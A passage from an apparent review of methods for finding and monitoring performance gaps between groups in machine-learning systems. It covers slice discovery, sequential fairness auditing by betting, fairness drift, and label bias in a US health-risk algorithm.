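Failing groups can be dangerous when they include the cases that matter most. Some models that detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays have learned to look for chest drains, the tubes doctors insert to treat the condition. These models do well on average but often miss collapsed lungs in patients without a drain, who may not have been treated yet. Hospitals may not record which X-rays show a drain, so a tester can't just compare the model's results for patients with and without one.

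Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, developed a method with three steps:

1. **Embed.** A separate model turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar images. Domino uses models such as CLIP, which has learned from images paired with text, so that a picture of a snowy street and the words "snowy street" get similar numbers.
2. **Cluster.** An algorithm groups images that have similar embeddings and on which the tested model made the same kind of prediction for the same true label. A setting determines how much weight the labels and predictions get. With too little, the clusters contain similar images but not many errors, and with too much, they contain errors that have nothing else in common.
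3. **Describe.** Domino averages the embeddings in a cluster and subtracts the average for the most common class. It then picks the phrase whose embedding matches the remainder best. For a cluster of missed trains, the subtraction removes what all trains share and may leave "snow".

The researchers also built the first large benchmark for such methods, with 1,235 cases. Each case had a dataset, a model and at least one known slice on which the model did badly. The slices were rare in the training data, lacked a feature that usually accompanied the right answer, or had many wrong labels. The data included everyday photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Domino found 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, and ranked the right name first in 35% of cases. For slices with a misleading feature, however, its clustering did worse than simply sorting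 the images by true label and prediction.

Domino needs only a model's outputs, so an outsider with access to the model could use it. But it relies on embeddings from another model to measure how similar images are. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that embeddings trained on web data may reflect social biases, and ask whether this makes some under-represented groups less likely to turn up as failing slices. If so, a tester could miss errors that affect the people a bias test is meant to protect.

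### Methods since Domino

Two images can look alike and still be misclassified for different reasons. Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023), in *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings*, therefore group errors by their source in the training data. They estimate how much leaving out each training image would change the model's error on a test image. They then compress each test image's thousands of influences into about 100 numbers and cluster the test images, so that those that depend on the training data in similar ways end up together.

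One cluster in a large image collection contained both vine snakes and clocks with hands. The training images that contributed most to the errors all showed clock hands, which the model apparently confused with thin snakes. Clusters can also reveal faults in the test. A news classifier put almost all of a cluster of 139 articles under "business", although most were labelled "science and technology". The articles were about technology companies, so the labels may have been wrong.

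On Domino's benchmark, influence embeddings did better than Domino in eight of nine combinations of data and failure type. For rare slices in everyday photographs, 65% of the images the method ranked highest belonged to the known slice, compared with 40% for Domino. On a second benchmark, with artificial images, the method found 91% of the planted failures and Domino found 64%, but 15% of the method's discoveries were false, compared with 7% of Domino's. The method also requires the training data and the model's internal parameters, which an outside auditor rarely has.

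Earlier methods could not directly measure whether the images in a slice belonged together unless somebody had already labelled which ones did. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2025) links each image to its nearest neighbours in the embedding and treats a slice as compact if it contains many of these links. Its algorithm looks for a set of limited size with both large errors and many internal links, and it works for any task in which the size of an error can be measured.

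This method also beat Domino on the benchmark. The share of the ten highest-ranked images that belonged to the known slice was 61% against Domino's 53% for rare slices, 47% against 36% for slices with a misleading feature, and 61% against 52% for slices with wrong labels. It also did much better on compactness, but that is the quantity it maximises, so the other results are stronger evidence. Yu and colleagues did not compare it with influence embeddings. The two methods can't be ranked from the figures in their papers, because Domino's results differ between them.

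All these methods can find a failure only if the test data contains examples of it. If a hospital's records include no cases of collapsed lungs without drains, clustering can't reveal that the model misses them.

### Faces in poor light

A tester who suspects that certain conditions matter can skip the clustering and record those conditions as columns in the test data. In *CIFA*, Aslam, Alsayed and colleagues (2026) did this for models that predict a person's sex from a photograph. They measured brightness and sharpness automatically and divided each into low, medium and high. For one dataset, they used existing labels for features such as glasses, hats and blur. They then combined these conditions with race, age and other personal attributes, and ranked the combinations by accuracy.

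The researchers trained two kinds of model on three public collections of faces. In the worst case, a model was right for 92.3% of people overall but for only 65.9% of those in one combination of personal attributes and visual conditions. The smallest gap, on a collection of celebrity photographs, was 7.5 points. These were research models, not commercial products, but the results suggest that tests on sharp photographs alone, such as NPL's, can miss gaps that appear only in poor images.

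Aslam and colleagues report the worst of many groups and give no confidence intervals. An accuracy of 65.9% could mean 29 correct answers out of 44, in which case the 95% interval would run from about 51% to 78%. Even if the researchers checked hundreds of groups, chance alone would be very unlikely to produce so many errors in a group of that size with a true accuracy of 92%. The gap is therefore probably real, but its size is very uncertain and likely exaggerated.

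Small group sizes also make it hard to judge attempts to fix the models. The researchers retrained each model in several ways and repeated the audit with the same groups. One method narrowed the largest gap from 26.4 to 16.7 points, but almost a third of that narrowing came from a fall in overall accuracy, from 92.3% to 89.4%. Another method lowered the worst group's accuracy on a different dataset from 71.7% to 68.6%. In groups of a few dozen people, some of these changes mean that the model classified only one or two photographs differently.

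### Do people draw the right conclusions?

A slice is a set of images with no description, so a person has to decide what they have in common. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested how well people do this. They trained a model to recognise objects in everyday photographs and ran two slice discovery methods, Domino and PlaneSpot, on its errors. PlaneSpot clusters images using the tested model's own internal representation. As a baseline, they made slices from randomly chosen errors.

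Fifteen computer science students each saw 12 slices of 20 photographs each and described where they thought the model was failing. The researchers then collected up to 40 photographs matching each description and measured the model's accuracy on them. They counted a description as correct if accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower than for the object in general. Of the 180 descriptions, 136 had enough matching photographs to check.

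The students were right for 73% of the Domino slices, 49% of the PlaneSpot slices and 35% of the random ones. Only the difference between the Domino and random slices was statistically significant. Domino helped, but the students still drew the wrong conclusion from more than a quarter of its slices.

Slices whose photographs seemed to belong together were no more reliable than slices in general. When at least 15 of the 20 photographs fitted a student's description, the description was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all Domino and PlaneSpot slices. Earlier researchers had often judged slice discovery by whether the images seemed to belong together, and this result suggests that was the wrong measure.

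This probably happens because the algorithms look for errors. Suppose a model misses 30% of trains, whether or not there is snow. An algorithm might return 20 photographs of trains in snow, 18 of which the model missed. Anyone looking at them would conclude that snow causes the errors, because the algorithm has left out the many photographs of trains in snow that the model recognised.

People also saw different things in the same slice. Three students looked at each one, and all three gave the same explanation for only 25% of the Domino and PlaneSpot slices, such as one that they agreed showed broccoli on pizza. For 30% of the slices, they gave three different explanations. If each explanation leads a company to collect different data, who looks at a slice could matter as much as which algorithm finds it.

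The study was small, and its participants were not experts on the images. The measured gap was also imprecise, with a standard error of about nine points with 40 matching photographs and about 14 points with 15 photographs, so some descriptions near the 20-point limit must have been misclassified. The researchers used CLIP to find matching photographs, which may have favoured Domino because it also uses CLIP.

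### Checking a suspicion on fresh data

Johnson and colleagues conclude that testers should use a slice to form a hypothesis, then check that hypothesis before acting on it. The check needs a representative sample of the group, including cases the system got right. The sample need not be large. If a system is right for 90% of people in general and a tester suspects it is right for only 70% of some group, testing about 40 members of the group gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap.

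The hardest part of testing a suspected group can be finding its members. Suppose a tester notices that a program for detecting abusive comments has flagged a few harmless ones about Muslims. Searching for the words "Muslim" and "Islam" would miss comments that refer to Muslims indirectly, for instance by mentioning Saudi Arabia. Yang, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *What Is Wrong with My Model?*, use large language models to find such cases, an approach they call semantic slicing.

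The tester enters a word or phrase, and a program called SemSlicer turns it into a yes-or-no question, such as whether a text is related to Muslims. A strong language model can improve the question and answer it for a few examples. A smaller, cheaper model then uses the question and those answers to sort the entire dataset. Sorting 6,000 comments cost between $0.26 and $9.56, compared with an estimated $432 for human workers.

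Yang and colleagues tested SemSlicer on 26 slices whose members were already known. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which is high only if a slice contains most of the right texts and few wrong ones. The best version averaged 76%, but scores varied widely between slices. Every version scored above 93% on comments about Muslims in one set of test sentences, but none scored above 33% on comments about men in a set of real online comments.

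Wrongly included texts tend to make a gap look smaller. If a program is right on 70% of the texts about a group and 90% of other texts, but half of the slice consists of other texts, its accuracy on the slice will be 80% and the gap will look half as large. Missing texts are harder to allow for. If the language model misses the same indirect references that the program under test gets wrong, the slice will contain mostly easy cases. Even so, SemSlicer's slices revealed all seven groups on which the tested programs did significantly worse, with one false alarm. Before relying on a slice, a tester can estimate both kinds of mistake by reading a random sample of the texts inside and outside it.

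Testers who look only at groups that are easy to compute will check few suspicions about where a model fails. Yang and colleagues examined the 20 most popular text projects on a website for sharing model evaluations. Nearly all the slices, or subsets of the data, were defined by existing labels or simple properties such as text length.

People outside an organisation may suspect failures that its staff would not think of. In 2021 Twitter held a bias bounty, a competition with prizes for evidence of harm from its photo-cropping algorithm. The winner, Bogdan Kulynych, altered artificial faces and found that the algorithm favoured ones that looked younger, slimmer and lighter-skinned. Another prizewinner, Roya Pakzad, showed that it favoured Latin script over Arabic.

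*An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties* (Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth, 2022) proposes a stricter format in which each participant submits a group and a model that works better for it. The operator checks the claimed improvement on data the participant has not seen and, if it is confirmed, uses the new model for that group. This leaves the hard search to many people with different ideas about where to look, while the operator only has to test their submissions.

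## How is a gap detected when it appears only over time?

A test describes a system only as it was when the tester collected the data. Hospitals, lenders and police forces use the same software for years, and a gap between groups can open long after the software has passed its test. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* defines "fairness drift" as a drift in performance that differs between groups. Organisations typically audit such systems once, at launch, and rarely monitor them afterwards, according to *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026).

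### How a gap opens after launch

One cause is a change in the population. In the earlier fraud example, 30% of the 1,000 people in group B had committed fraud. Suppose that falls to 15%, and the system still flags 60% of fraudsters and 17% of innocent people. It now makes 90 correct flags and 146 wrong ones in group B, so precision there falls from 60% to 38%, while precision in group A stays at 60%. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) proves that some fairness measures stay fixed under this kind of change and others can change. Error rates stay fixed because each is calculated only among people with the outcome or only among people without it. Precision and selection rates combine the two, so they change.

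Changes in record-keeping can have a similar effect. If a hospital adopts a new computer system that drops patients' earlier visits, a model that relies on those visits will underestimate the patients' risk. If the hospital mainly serves one ethnic group, a gap opens even though nobody's health has changed.

An operator can also open a gap by changing a setting, such as the threshold in police face recognition.

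Finally, a system's decisions can change the data it later receives. For example, if a lender refuses a borrower, that borrower cannot build a record of repayment. In a lending simulation in *FairSense* (2025), this kind of feedback widened the difference between two groups' approval rates until it exceeded the permitted amount.

### A gap that moved while the system stood still

Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, reassesses each home every three years to set its owner's property tax. Between reassessments, assessed values stay fixed while market prices change. *Fairness Drift* (Liu, 2026) compares assessed values with sale prices. If the tax is fair, the ratio of assessed value to sale price is the same for cheap and expensive homes. In the southern suburbs in 2017, the ratio was about 27% lower for a home that sold for twice as much, so owners of cheap homes paid too large a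 share of the tax.

That difference then shrank to about 23% before the county had changed a single value. Prices were rising fastest in the cheapest neighbourhoods, which made the frozen values there less excessive. (Chance variation in sale prices produces some difference even when valuations are right on average, so the change is more informative than the level.)

The county introduced a new machine-learning model in Chicago in 2021, and the corresponding difference fell from about 26% to 14%. The same model had no measurable effect in the southern suburbs in 2023. Market changes had already corrected part of the problem there. Then annual price growth in the cheapest southern neighbourhoods dropped from 19% to 4%, so the new values were too high in the places where prices had been rising fastest. A tester who saw only one of these areas could have credited or blamed the model for the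 effects of market changes. The evidence for the Chicago improvement is only moderately strong, with a p-value of 0.03 in one version of the analysis and 0.08 in another, because the county has only three reassessment areas to compare.

### Ten years of surgical predictions

The longest study of group gaps over time, *Emerging algorithmic bias* (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025), used records of 1.74 million operations at US veterans' hospitals. The researchers based the design of their models on a risk calculator that surgeons use, and trained them on operations from 2013 to predict death, unplanned readmission and pneumonia within 30 days. They then tested the models every quarter from 2014 to 2023. They left one version of each model unchanged and recalibrated the other whenever its predictions for patients as a whole became less reliable, which happened twice for deaths, six times for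 readmissions and four times for pneumonia.

| Model | Gap | Without updates | With updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | Accuracy, Black and white patients | Widened | Both groups improved, but the gap remained |
| Readmission | Accuracy, women and men | Widened | Returned to near its original size |
| Death | Accuracy, women and men | Widened | Widened less |
| Pneumonia | Accuracy, women and men | Widened | No clear effect |
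| Pneumonia | Calibration, women and men | Narrowed, because predictions for men got worse | Stayed stable, and was larger than without updates in later years |

The widening trends all had p-values below 0.01. Gaps in calibration by race were generally stable, with or without updates.

Accuracy is a poor guide to who was harmed. Only about 1% of patients died and 2% developed pneumonia, so accuracy in those models depends almost entirely on patients who did not have the predicted outcome. At the start, all three models were 9 to 12.5 percentage points more accurate for women than for men, but women's true positive rate was 14 points lower for readmission and 18 points lower for pneumonia. A hospital that monitored only accuracy would have concluded that the models served women better.

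Even this dataset includes only about 3,700 operations on women per quarter, with fewer than 40 deaths among them. If the model correctly predicts 80% of those deaths, its quarterly true positive rate has a standard error of more than six percentage points.

### Does retraining narrow the gap?

Davis and colleagues found that updates could narrow a gap, widen it or leave it unchanged. They suggest that the pneumonia updates improved calibration more for men because men had ten times as many operations as women and so made up most of the data.

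The choice of retraining data can also affect gaps between groups. Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026), in *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*, simulated retraining with data from 496 people under 20 with type 1 diabetes. Their models predicted which weeks carried a high risk of severe high blood sugar. They divided each of four datasets into six batches by date and compared several ways of updating. Retraining on the latest batch alone consistently widened gaps by sex, age and caregivers' education and income, while retraining on all past data kept the gaps smaller and steadier.

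Each batch contained only about 17 to 30 people, so the sizes of these gaps are very uncertain. Retraining on a random sample of past data, no bigger than one batch, worked about as well as using all of it. The problem therefore seems to be the narrow range of patients in the latest batch rather than the amount of data.

Retraining can also make a model worse when doctors have acted on the old model's warnings. If a warning leads doctors to save a patient, the records show a high-risk patient who survived, and the next model learns that such patients are safe. HealthDay's *No Universally Effective Model Updating Approach Available in ICU Setting* (2023) reports on a simulation based on 130,000 intensive-care admissions, in which retraining a model that predicts deaths reduced its specificity (the share of survivors it correctly leaves unflagged) by 9 to 39%. The study measured overall performance,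 but a gap between groups would open if doctors acted on warnings more often for one group than another.

Comparing measured gaps before and after an update can misstate how much the true gap changed. Testers usually ignore a gap's direction, so chance differences in either direction count as gaps. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (Ceross and Zhu, 2026) gives an example in which the old model has a true positive rate of 50% in both groups, and the new one has 50% in one group and 55% in the other. The true gap has grown by five points. But with 500 people from one group and 2,000 from the other, chance alone gives the old model an average measured gap of two points, so the update appears to add only three. Averaging over ten periods makes this estimate look more precise but doesn't correct the error.

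Signed gaps, which record which group has the higher rate, avoid this bias. Ceross and Zhu also recommend publishing each group's own rates, since an update can narrow a gap just by making the system worse for the better-served group.

### Why a weekly significance test raises false alarms

An operator who wants to catch drift might test the gap every Monday, using all the data so far, and raise an alarm whenever the p-value is below 0.05. Each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, but the operator gets a new chance every week. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* gives the probability of at least one false alarm when there is no real difference:

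| Number of tests | Probability of a false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 50 | 32% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |

Fifty tests is about a year of weekly testing. If each test used only that week's data, the results would be independent and the probability of at least one false alarm would be even higher, about 93% after 52 weeks. When data accumulate, successive tests share most of their observations, so the probability rises more slowly. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) points out that it still approaches 100% if testing never stops.

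Medical researchers solved part of this problem in the 1970s. If they plan ten tests in advance, they can keep the overall probability of a false positive at 5% by requiring a p-value below 0.0107 at each test, according to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*. Unlike a clinical trial, though, a deployed system usually has no planned end.

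### Betting against the system

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, developed a test that stays valid however often the tester looks. An imaginary gambler who suspects that the system is unfair starts with a wealth of 1. The tester takes one person from each group at a time, and the gambler bets on which of them the system will flag. To compare false positive rates, the tester uses only people without the outcome. After each pair, the wealth changes as follows:

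$$\text{new wealth} = \text{old wealth} \times \left[1 + \lambda \,(\text{flag}_A - \text{flag}_B)\right]$$

A flag counts as 1 and no flag as 0. The stake, λ, is the share of wealth the gambler risks, chosen before seeing the pair, and a negative stake is a bet on group B. With a stake of 0.5, the wealth grows by half if the system flags only the person from group A, halves if it flags only the person from group B, and stays the same if it flags both people or neither.

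Here is a short run with a constant stake of 0.5:

| Pair | Flagged | Wealth afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A only | 1.50 |
| 2 | Neither | 1.50 |
| 3 | A only | 2.25 |
| 4 | B only | 1.13 |
| 5 | A only | 1.69 |
| 6 | Both | 1.69 |
| 7 | A only | 2.53 |
| 8 | A only | 3.80 |
| 9 | A only | 5.70 |
| 10 | A only | 8.54 |
| 11 | A only | 12.81 |
| 12 | A only | 19.22 |
| 13 | A only | 28.83 |

For a false-alarm probability α of 5%, the tester raises the alarm when the wealth reaches 1/α, or 20, which happens here at pair 13.

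If the system flags both groups equally often, gains and losses balance, so the gambler's expected wealth is always 1. Suppose the gambler still had a more than 5% chance of ever reaching 20. Since wealth can never be negative, a gambler who stopped at 20 would then have an average wealth of more than 20 × 5%, or 1, which contradicts the expected value of 1. The probability of ever reaching 20 is therefore at most 5%, even if the tester checks after every pair for years. Mathematicians call this Ville's inequality.

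Chugg and colleagues adjust the stake after each pair according to earlier results, which is important for detecting drift. A gambler who always staked half would probably lose nearly everything while the system was fair, and would need a long time to recover once a gap opened. An adaptive gambler stakes little until the results start to favour one side. The researchers proved that with adaptive stakes, the wait for an alarm, counted from when the drift begins, depends on the size of the gap in much the same way as if the system had been unfair from the start. The guarantee requires the gap to persist, so the test may miss one that opens and closes again.

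The betting method was compared with repeated ordinary tests on credit, census and insurance data. In one experiment, an unfair model replaced a fair one after 400 steps. Ordinary tests without a correction produced far too many false alarms. Tests with a strict correction were slower than the betting method and still sometimes exceeded their limit on false alarms after the change. In a separate simulation of surveys with no real effects, *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) also found that checking ordinary tests every ten respondents severely inflated the false-alarm rate. A test designed for continuous checking kept the rate below 5%.

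### Fast alarms or few false ones

The gambler needs more pairs when the gap is smaller or the limit on false alarms is stricter. Suppose a system gets 10% of group A wrong and 5% of group B. With the best possible stake, about 0.36, the wealth takes around 330 pairs on average to reach 20, the threshold for a 5% false-alarm probability. If the tester allows only 1%, the wealth must reach 100, which takes about 500 pairs. A gap half as large, 7.5% against 5%, takes about 1,100 pairs at the 5% level. A real gambler has to learn the best stake along the way, so detection takes longer.

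If the operator learns the outcomes of 20 people from the smaller group each week, collecting 330 pairs takes about 16 weeks and collecting 500 takes 25. The stricter alarm would therefore leave the group exposed to the gap for about two more months.

Many systems also have a small gap from the beginning, which would eventually trigger an alarm without any drift. Chugg and colleagues therefore offer a version that tests whether the gap exceeds a tolerance. It subtracts the tolerance from each difference and runs two games, one for each direction, raising an alarm when either reaches 40. This takes longer the closer the gap is to the tolerance. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) tries another sequential test, which can also stop early to declare that a system complies. When the gap was near the tolerance, the test often reached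 no verdict within a realistic number of queries. Comparing true positive rates took more data than comparing selection rates.

An older method, CUSUM, adds up how far the gap exceeds its normal level in each period, resets to zero whenever the total would become negative, and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit. It can react quickly to a new problem because the resets keep a long fair period from offsetting it. But it will eventually raise a false alarm, so users set the limit according to how often they will accept one. *KAISEN* tested CUSUM on simulated patients and counted 27 false alarms and eight missed changes at one setting. These errors depended much more on which simulated patients the monitor followed than on which disease the model predicted, so a limit that works in one hospital may fail in another.

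### When outcomes arrive late

All these waiting times start only when the outcomes are known. If a gap opens today in a score that predicts reoffending within two years, the alarm comes at least two years later, and by then the faulty system may have scored thousands more people. A faster test needs fewer cases to detect the gap, but it doesn't shorten the wait for each outcome.

Testing before all outcomes have arrived can create a false gap. If new arrests usually take longer to appear in the records for one group of defendants, more of that group's correct flags will look like mistakes after six months. A tester should therefore compare only people with complete follow-up. Davis and colleagues left out operations from the last quarter of 2023 for this reason, even though their outcomes took only 30 days.

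An operator can get an earlier warning by tracking an outcome that arrives sooner, such as a missed payment instead of a default. This helps only if the early outcome predicts the later one equally well in each group, which the operator has to check on older cases.

### What a monitor can check without outcomes

A runtime monitor is a program that tracks a system's decisions as they are made. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (2025) describes monitors for deployed systems whose inner workings are hidden. In *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness*, Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2025) wrote fairness rules in a language for checking data streams. The same group's *FairMon* (2026) adds a live display where staff can watch the measures change. It is intended for decisions in areas such as lending, hiring and criminal justice.

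Without outcome data, such a monitor can still track each group's selection rate, score distribution and frequency of missing fields. Tracking missing fields could reveal the hospital's lost visits on the day the new computer system starts.

*Algorithmic Fairness* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2025) describes what a monitor can determine from decisions alone. The monitor can calculate the exact share of each group approved so far by counting. It can't determine the long-run share without assumptions about how the system may change, since a lender that has refused everyone in a group for a year might approve everyone starting tomorrow. Estimating today's probability of approval also requires an assumption, because today's decisions are few and older ones may reflect a different probability.

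Cano and colleagues also distinguish a monitor that is probably right at any given moment from one that is probably right the whole time it runs. An ordinary 95% interval, recalculated every week, offers only the first guarantee, and over enough weeks it will almost certainly be wrong at least once.

Selection rates are an unreliable substitute for error rates. When fraud in group B fell from 30% to 15%, the system flagged 24% of the group instead of 30%, although neither error rate had changed. A system can also flag the same share of a group as before but be wrong about more of the people it flags. An alarm based only on decisions is therefore a reason to investigate a random sample of recent cases, including some the system did not flag.

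### Who monitors deployed systems?

Few published studies have continuously monitored gaps between groups in real use. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*, a 2026 review, found only a handful of studies that checked performance by race, sex or socioeconomic status. Those studies found calibration drift and unequal false positive rates. From late 2020 to mid-2022, an early warning system called CHARTwatch alerted hospital staff to patients at risk of death or transfer to intensive care. *Equity Signals from a Deployed Early Warning Model* found that its true positive rate was similar across groups, but that among patients who did not deteriorate, it gave more false alarms for the oldest.

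Courts and legislators have mostly set fixed dates for checks, such as New York City's annual audits of hiring software. Liu lists other examples:

- **Meta** had to report to an independent reviewer every four months under a 2022 settlement with the US government, with court oversight until June 2026.
- **Colorado** passed a law in 2024 that required assessments at deployment, every year and within 90 days of a major change. In 2026 the state replaced it with a law that requires none.
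- **The European Union** requires providers of high-risk systems to collect performance data throughout a system's life, but its AI Act doesn't specify what result should trigger a review.

None of these rules ties the timing of an audit to changes in the population or market. Liu argues that audits should be timed by changes in the market instead of by fixed dates. In Cook County, for example, a large difference in price growth between cheap and expensive neighbourhoods could trigger a new test. The county could check this from sale prices alone, but for most systems an operator would first have to work out which changes are likely to affect one group more than another. Scheduled audits remain useful for changes that nobody thought to monitor.

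## Why does the system err more for one group?

A test or a monitor can reveal a gap between groups without revealing its cause, and the remedy depends on the cause. More data may help if the model was trained on too few members of a group. But if the outcome it was trained to predict means something different for that group, more of the same data won't fix the problem, because the model will only get better at predicting the wrong outcome.

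A tester should start with the recorded outcome, because every error rate depends on it. An outcome has label bias if it measures what the operator cares about better for one group than for another. Comparing predictions with that outcome can't reveal the bias, because both contain it.

### A health score that predicted spending

US health systems offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments, to patients with complex needs. The help is expensive, so they use software to help choose who gets it. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) tested one of the largest on the records of 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients at an academic hospital. The hospital automatically selected patients for its programme if they scored above the 97th percentile, and asked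 doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

Black patients were more ill than White patients with the same score, so the score did not measure need equally well for both groups. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia. These severity measurements are a useful check because a count of diagnoses depends partly on doctors' judgement.

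The algorithm's maker had trained it to predict each patient's medical costs over the following year, and it did this about equally well for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients, so a tester who checked calibration against cost would have found almost no bias. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. An accurate prediction of cost therefore ranks a Black patient below an equally ill White patient, even though the algorithm did not use race.

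All the patients had insurance, so lack of insurance can't explain the difference in spending. The researchers point to other barriers, such as transport and childcare, to Black patients' lower trust in the health system, and to differences in how doctors perceive them.

### From 17.7% to 46.5%

Black patients made up 17.7% of those the hospital selected automatically. To measure how much the bias affected this share, the researchers simulated replacing White patients above the cut-off with Black patients below it who had more chronic conditions. They continued until the Black and White patients at the margin were equally ill, which raised the share of Black patients to 46.5%.

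This is not a forecast of what a better algorithm would achieve. The swaps used patients' actual conditions, which an algorithm would have to predict, and they only ever replaced White patients with Black ones. The researchers also trained three new algorithms that differed only in the outcome they predicted. None used race. The results for the top 3% of patients show a smaller change:

| Outcome predicted | Black patients' share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
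|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected. It also identified fewer of the most expensive patients, which would matter to a hospital that ran the programme mainly to save money. However, the researchers note that these programmes work mainly by preventing medical crises and don't reduce costs overall.

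Doctors did little to correct the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. The share would have been 18.3% if doctors had picked at random among patients with similar scores, a difference that could be due to chance. It would have been 26.9% if they had picked the patients with the worst predicted health at each score.

### What changed after the study

The algorithm's maker repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients with the same scores. The company and the researchers then tried predicting a combination of health and cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. This was a trial on the company's data, and the company was still planning to release the improved version when the study came out.

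*Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021) reports that, across the dozens of organisations its authors worked with, algorithms built to predict the wrong outcome were far more common than algorithms built to predict the right one but less accurate for some groups. For example, emergency departments rank patients partly by the resources they are likely to use, which vary with race and insurance even among equally urgent cases. Clinics predict who will miss an appointment without distinguishing people who chose not to come from people who had no transport. These organisations are not a random sample, so the finding doesn't show how common label bias is in general.

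Many audits still take the outcome for granted. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, argue that an audit should name the stand-in measure an organisation chose, explain why it represents the real goal and list the alternatives. New York City's hiring audits, which compare selection rates, require none of this. (Ragnedda and Ruiu attribute the rise to 46.5% to a better measure of need, but that figure comes from the swaps.)

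### The four steps of the Playbook

The *Playbook* turns the 2019 test into a procedure for any organisation:

1. List every algorithm in use, including simple scoring rules, and make one senior person responsible for the list.
2. Write down what each algorithm should predict and what it actually predicts, then test the riskiest mismatches.
3. Retrain a biased algorithm on an outcome closer to the right one. If that is impossible, collect better data or stop using the algorithm.
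4. Document every algorithm, audit regularly, let staff report concerns safely and give a permanent team responsibility for all this.

The test in step 2 plots the score on the horizontal axis and the average of the outcome that the algorithm should predict on the vertical axis, with a separate line for each group. If one line is higher, members of that group need to be worse off to get the same score.

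Organisations rarely have a perfect measure of the right outcome, or they could have trained the algorithm on it. The *Playbook* therefore recommends using several imperfect measures. If diagnoses, blood tests and blood pressure all show a gap in the same direction, a fault in one of them probably doesn't explain it. But all three come only from people who see a doctor, so they could all understate the needs of people who don't.

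The best measure also depends on the decision. In emergency triage, missing a critical patient is much worse than assessing a healthy one sooner than necessary, so for one hospital, the team asked emergency doctors and nurses which conditions they would least want to miss. The existing system caught these conditions much more often in White patients than in Black patients.

### Outcomes that exist for only some people

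A lender learns whether approved borrowers repay, but never learns what refused applicants would have done. Researchers call such outcomes selective labels. Suppose a lender has these records:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Approved and repaid | 720 | 450 |
| Approved and defaulted | 80 | 50 |
| Refused, outcome unknown | 200 | 500 |

In both groups, 10% of approved borrowers defaulted. To measure how often the lender refuses people who would have repaid, a tester needs information about the 700 refused applicants.

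One option is to estimate refused applicants' outcomes from those of approved applicants with similar records. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) uses causal diagrams to show that this kind of extrapolation works if approval depended only on features in the data. If loan officers also considered something unrecorded, such as an applicant's manner in an interview, refused applicants may differ from approved ones with the same record.

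Another option is to calculate bounds, the lowest and highest values that fit the data. If every refused applicant would have defaulted, the lender wrongly refused nobody. If all would have repaid, it wrongly refused 200 of 920 good borrowers in group A (22%) and 500 of 950 in group B (53%). The ranges of 0–22% and 0–53% overlap, so the records alone can't establish a gap.

The ranges narrow if we assume that at least half of the refused applicants in each group would have repaid. The rate of wrongful refusals is then between 12% and 22% for group A and between 36% and 53% for group B, so the lender must have refused good borrowers in group B at a higher rate. This conclusion holds as long as more than a quarter of group B's refused applicants would have repaid, so the tester can ask whether a lower share is believable.

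The tester can learn more if chance determined who made each decision. Suppose the lender assigns applications to loan officers in rotation. A strict officer approves 600 of 1,000 group B applicants, and 48 default. A lenient officer approves 900 of another 1,000, and 108 default. The two sets of applicants should be alike on average, so the extra 300 approvals represent people the strict officer would have refused, and 60 of them (20%) default.

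This method depends on three assumptions:

- The rotation really is as good as random, with no difficult cases diverted to a particular officer.
- The lenient officer approves everyone the strict officer would approve.
- The officers affect repayment only by approving or refusing, and not by offering different interest rates, for example.

Even then, nobody knows how many of the 100 applicants whom the lenient officer refused would have defaulted. The tester can combine the two methods and conclude that between 10.8% and 20.8% of all group B applicants would have defaulted.

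Collecting the missing outcomes is more reliable. The lender could approve a small random sample of applicants it would normally refuse, and accept some extra defaults. The *Playbook* describes a cheaper case, in which a healthcare organisation wanted to find patients with high blood sugar. The common approach treats untested patients as if their blood sugar were low. The organisation instead trained an algorithm only on tested patients, used it to score everyone, and planned to send home testing kits to the untested patients with the highest scores. In early results, these patients were disproportionately patients of colour and people from poorer neighbourhoods.

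### Too little data, the wrong model or noise

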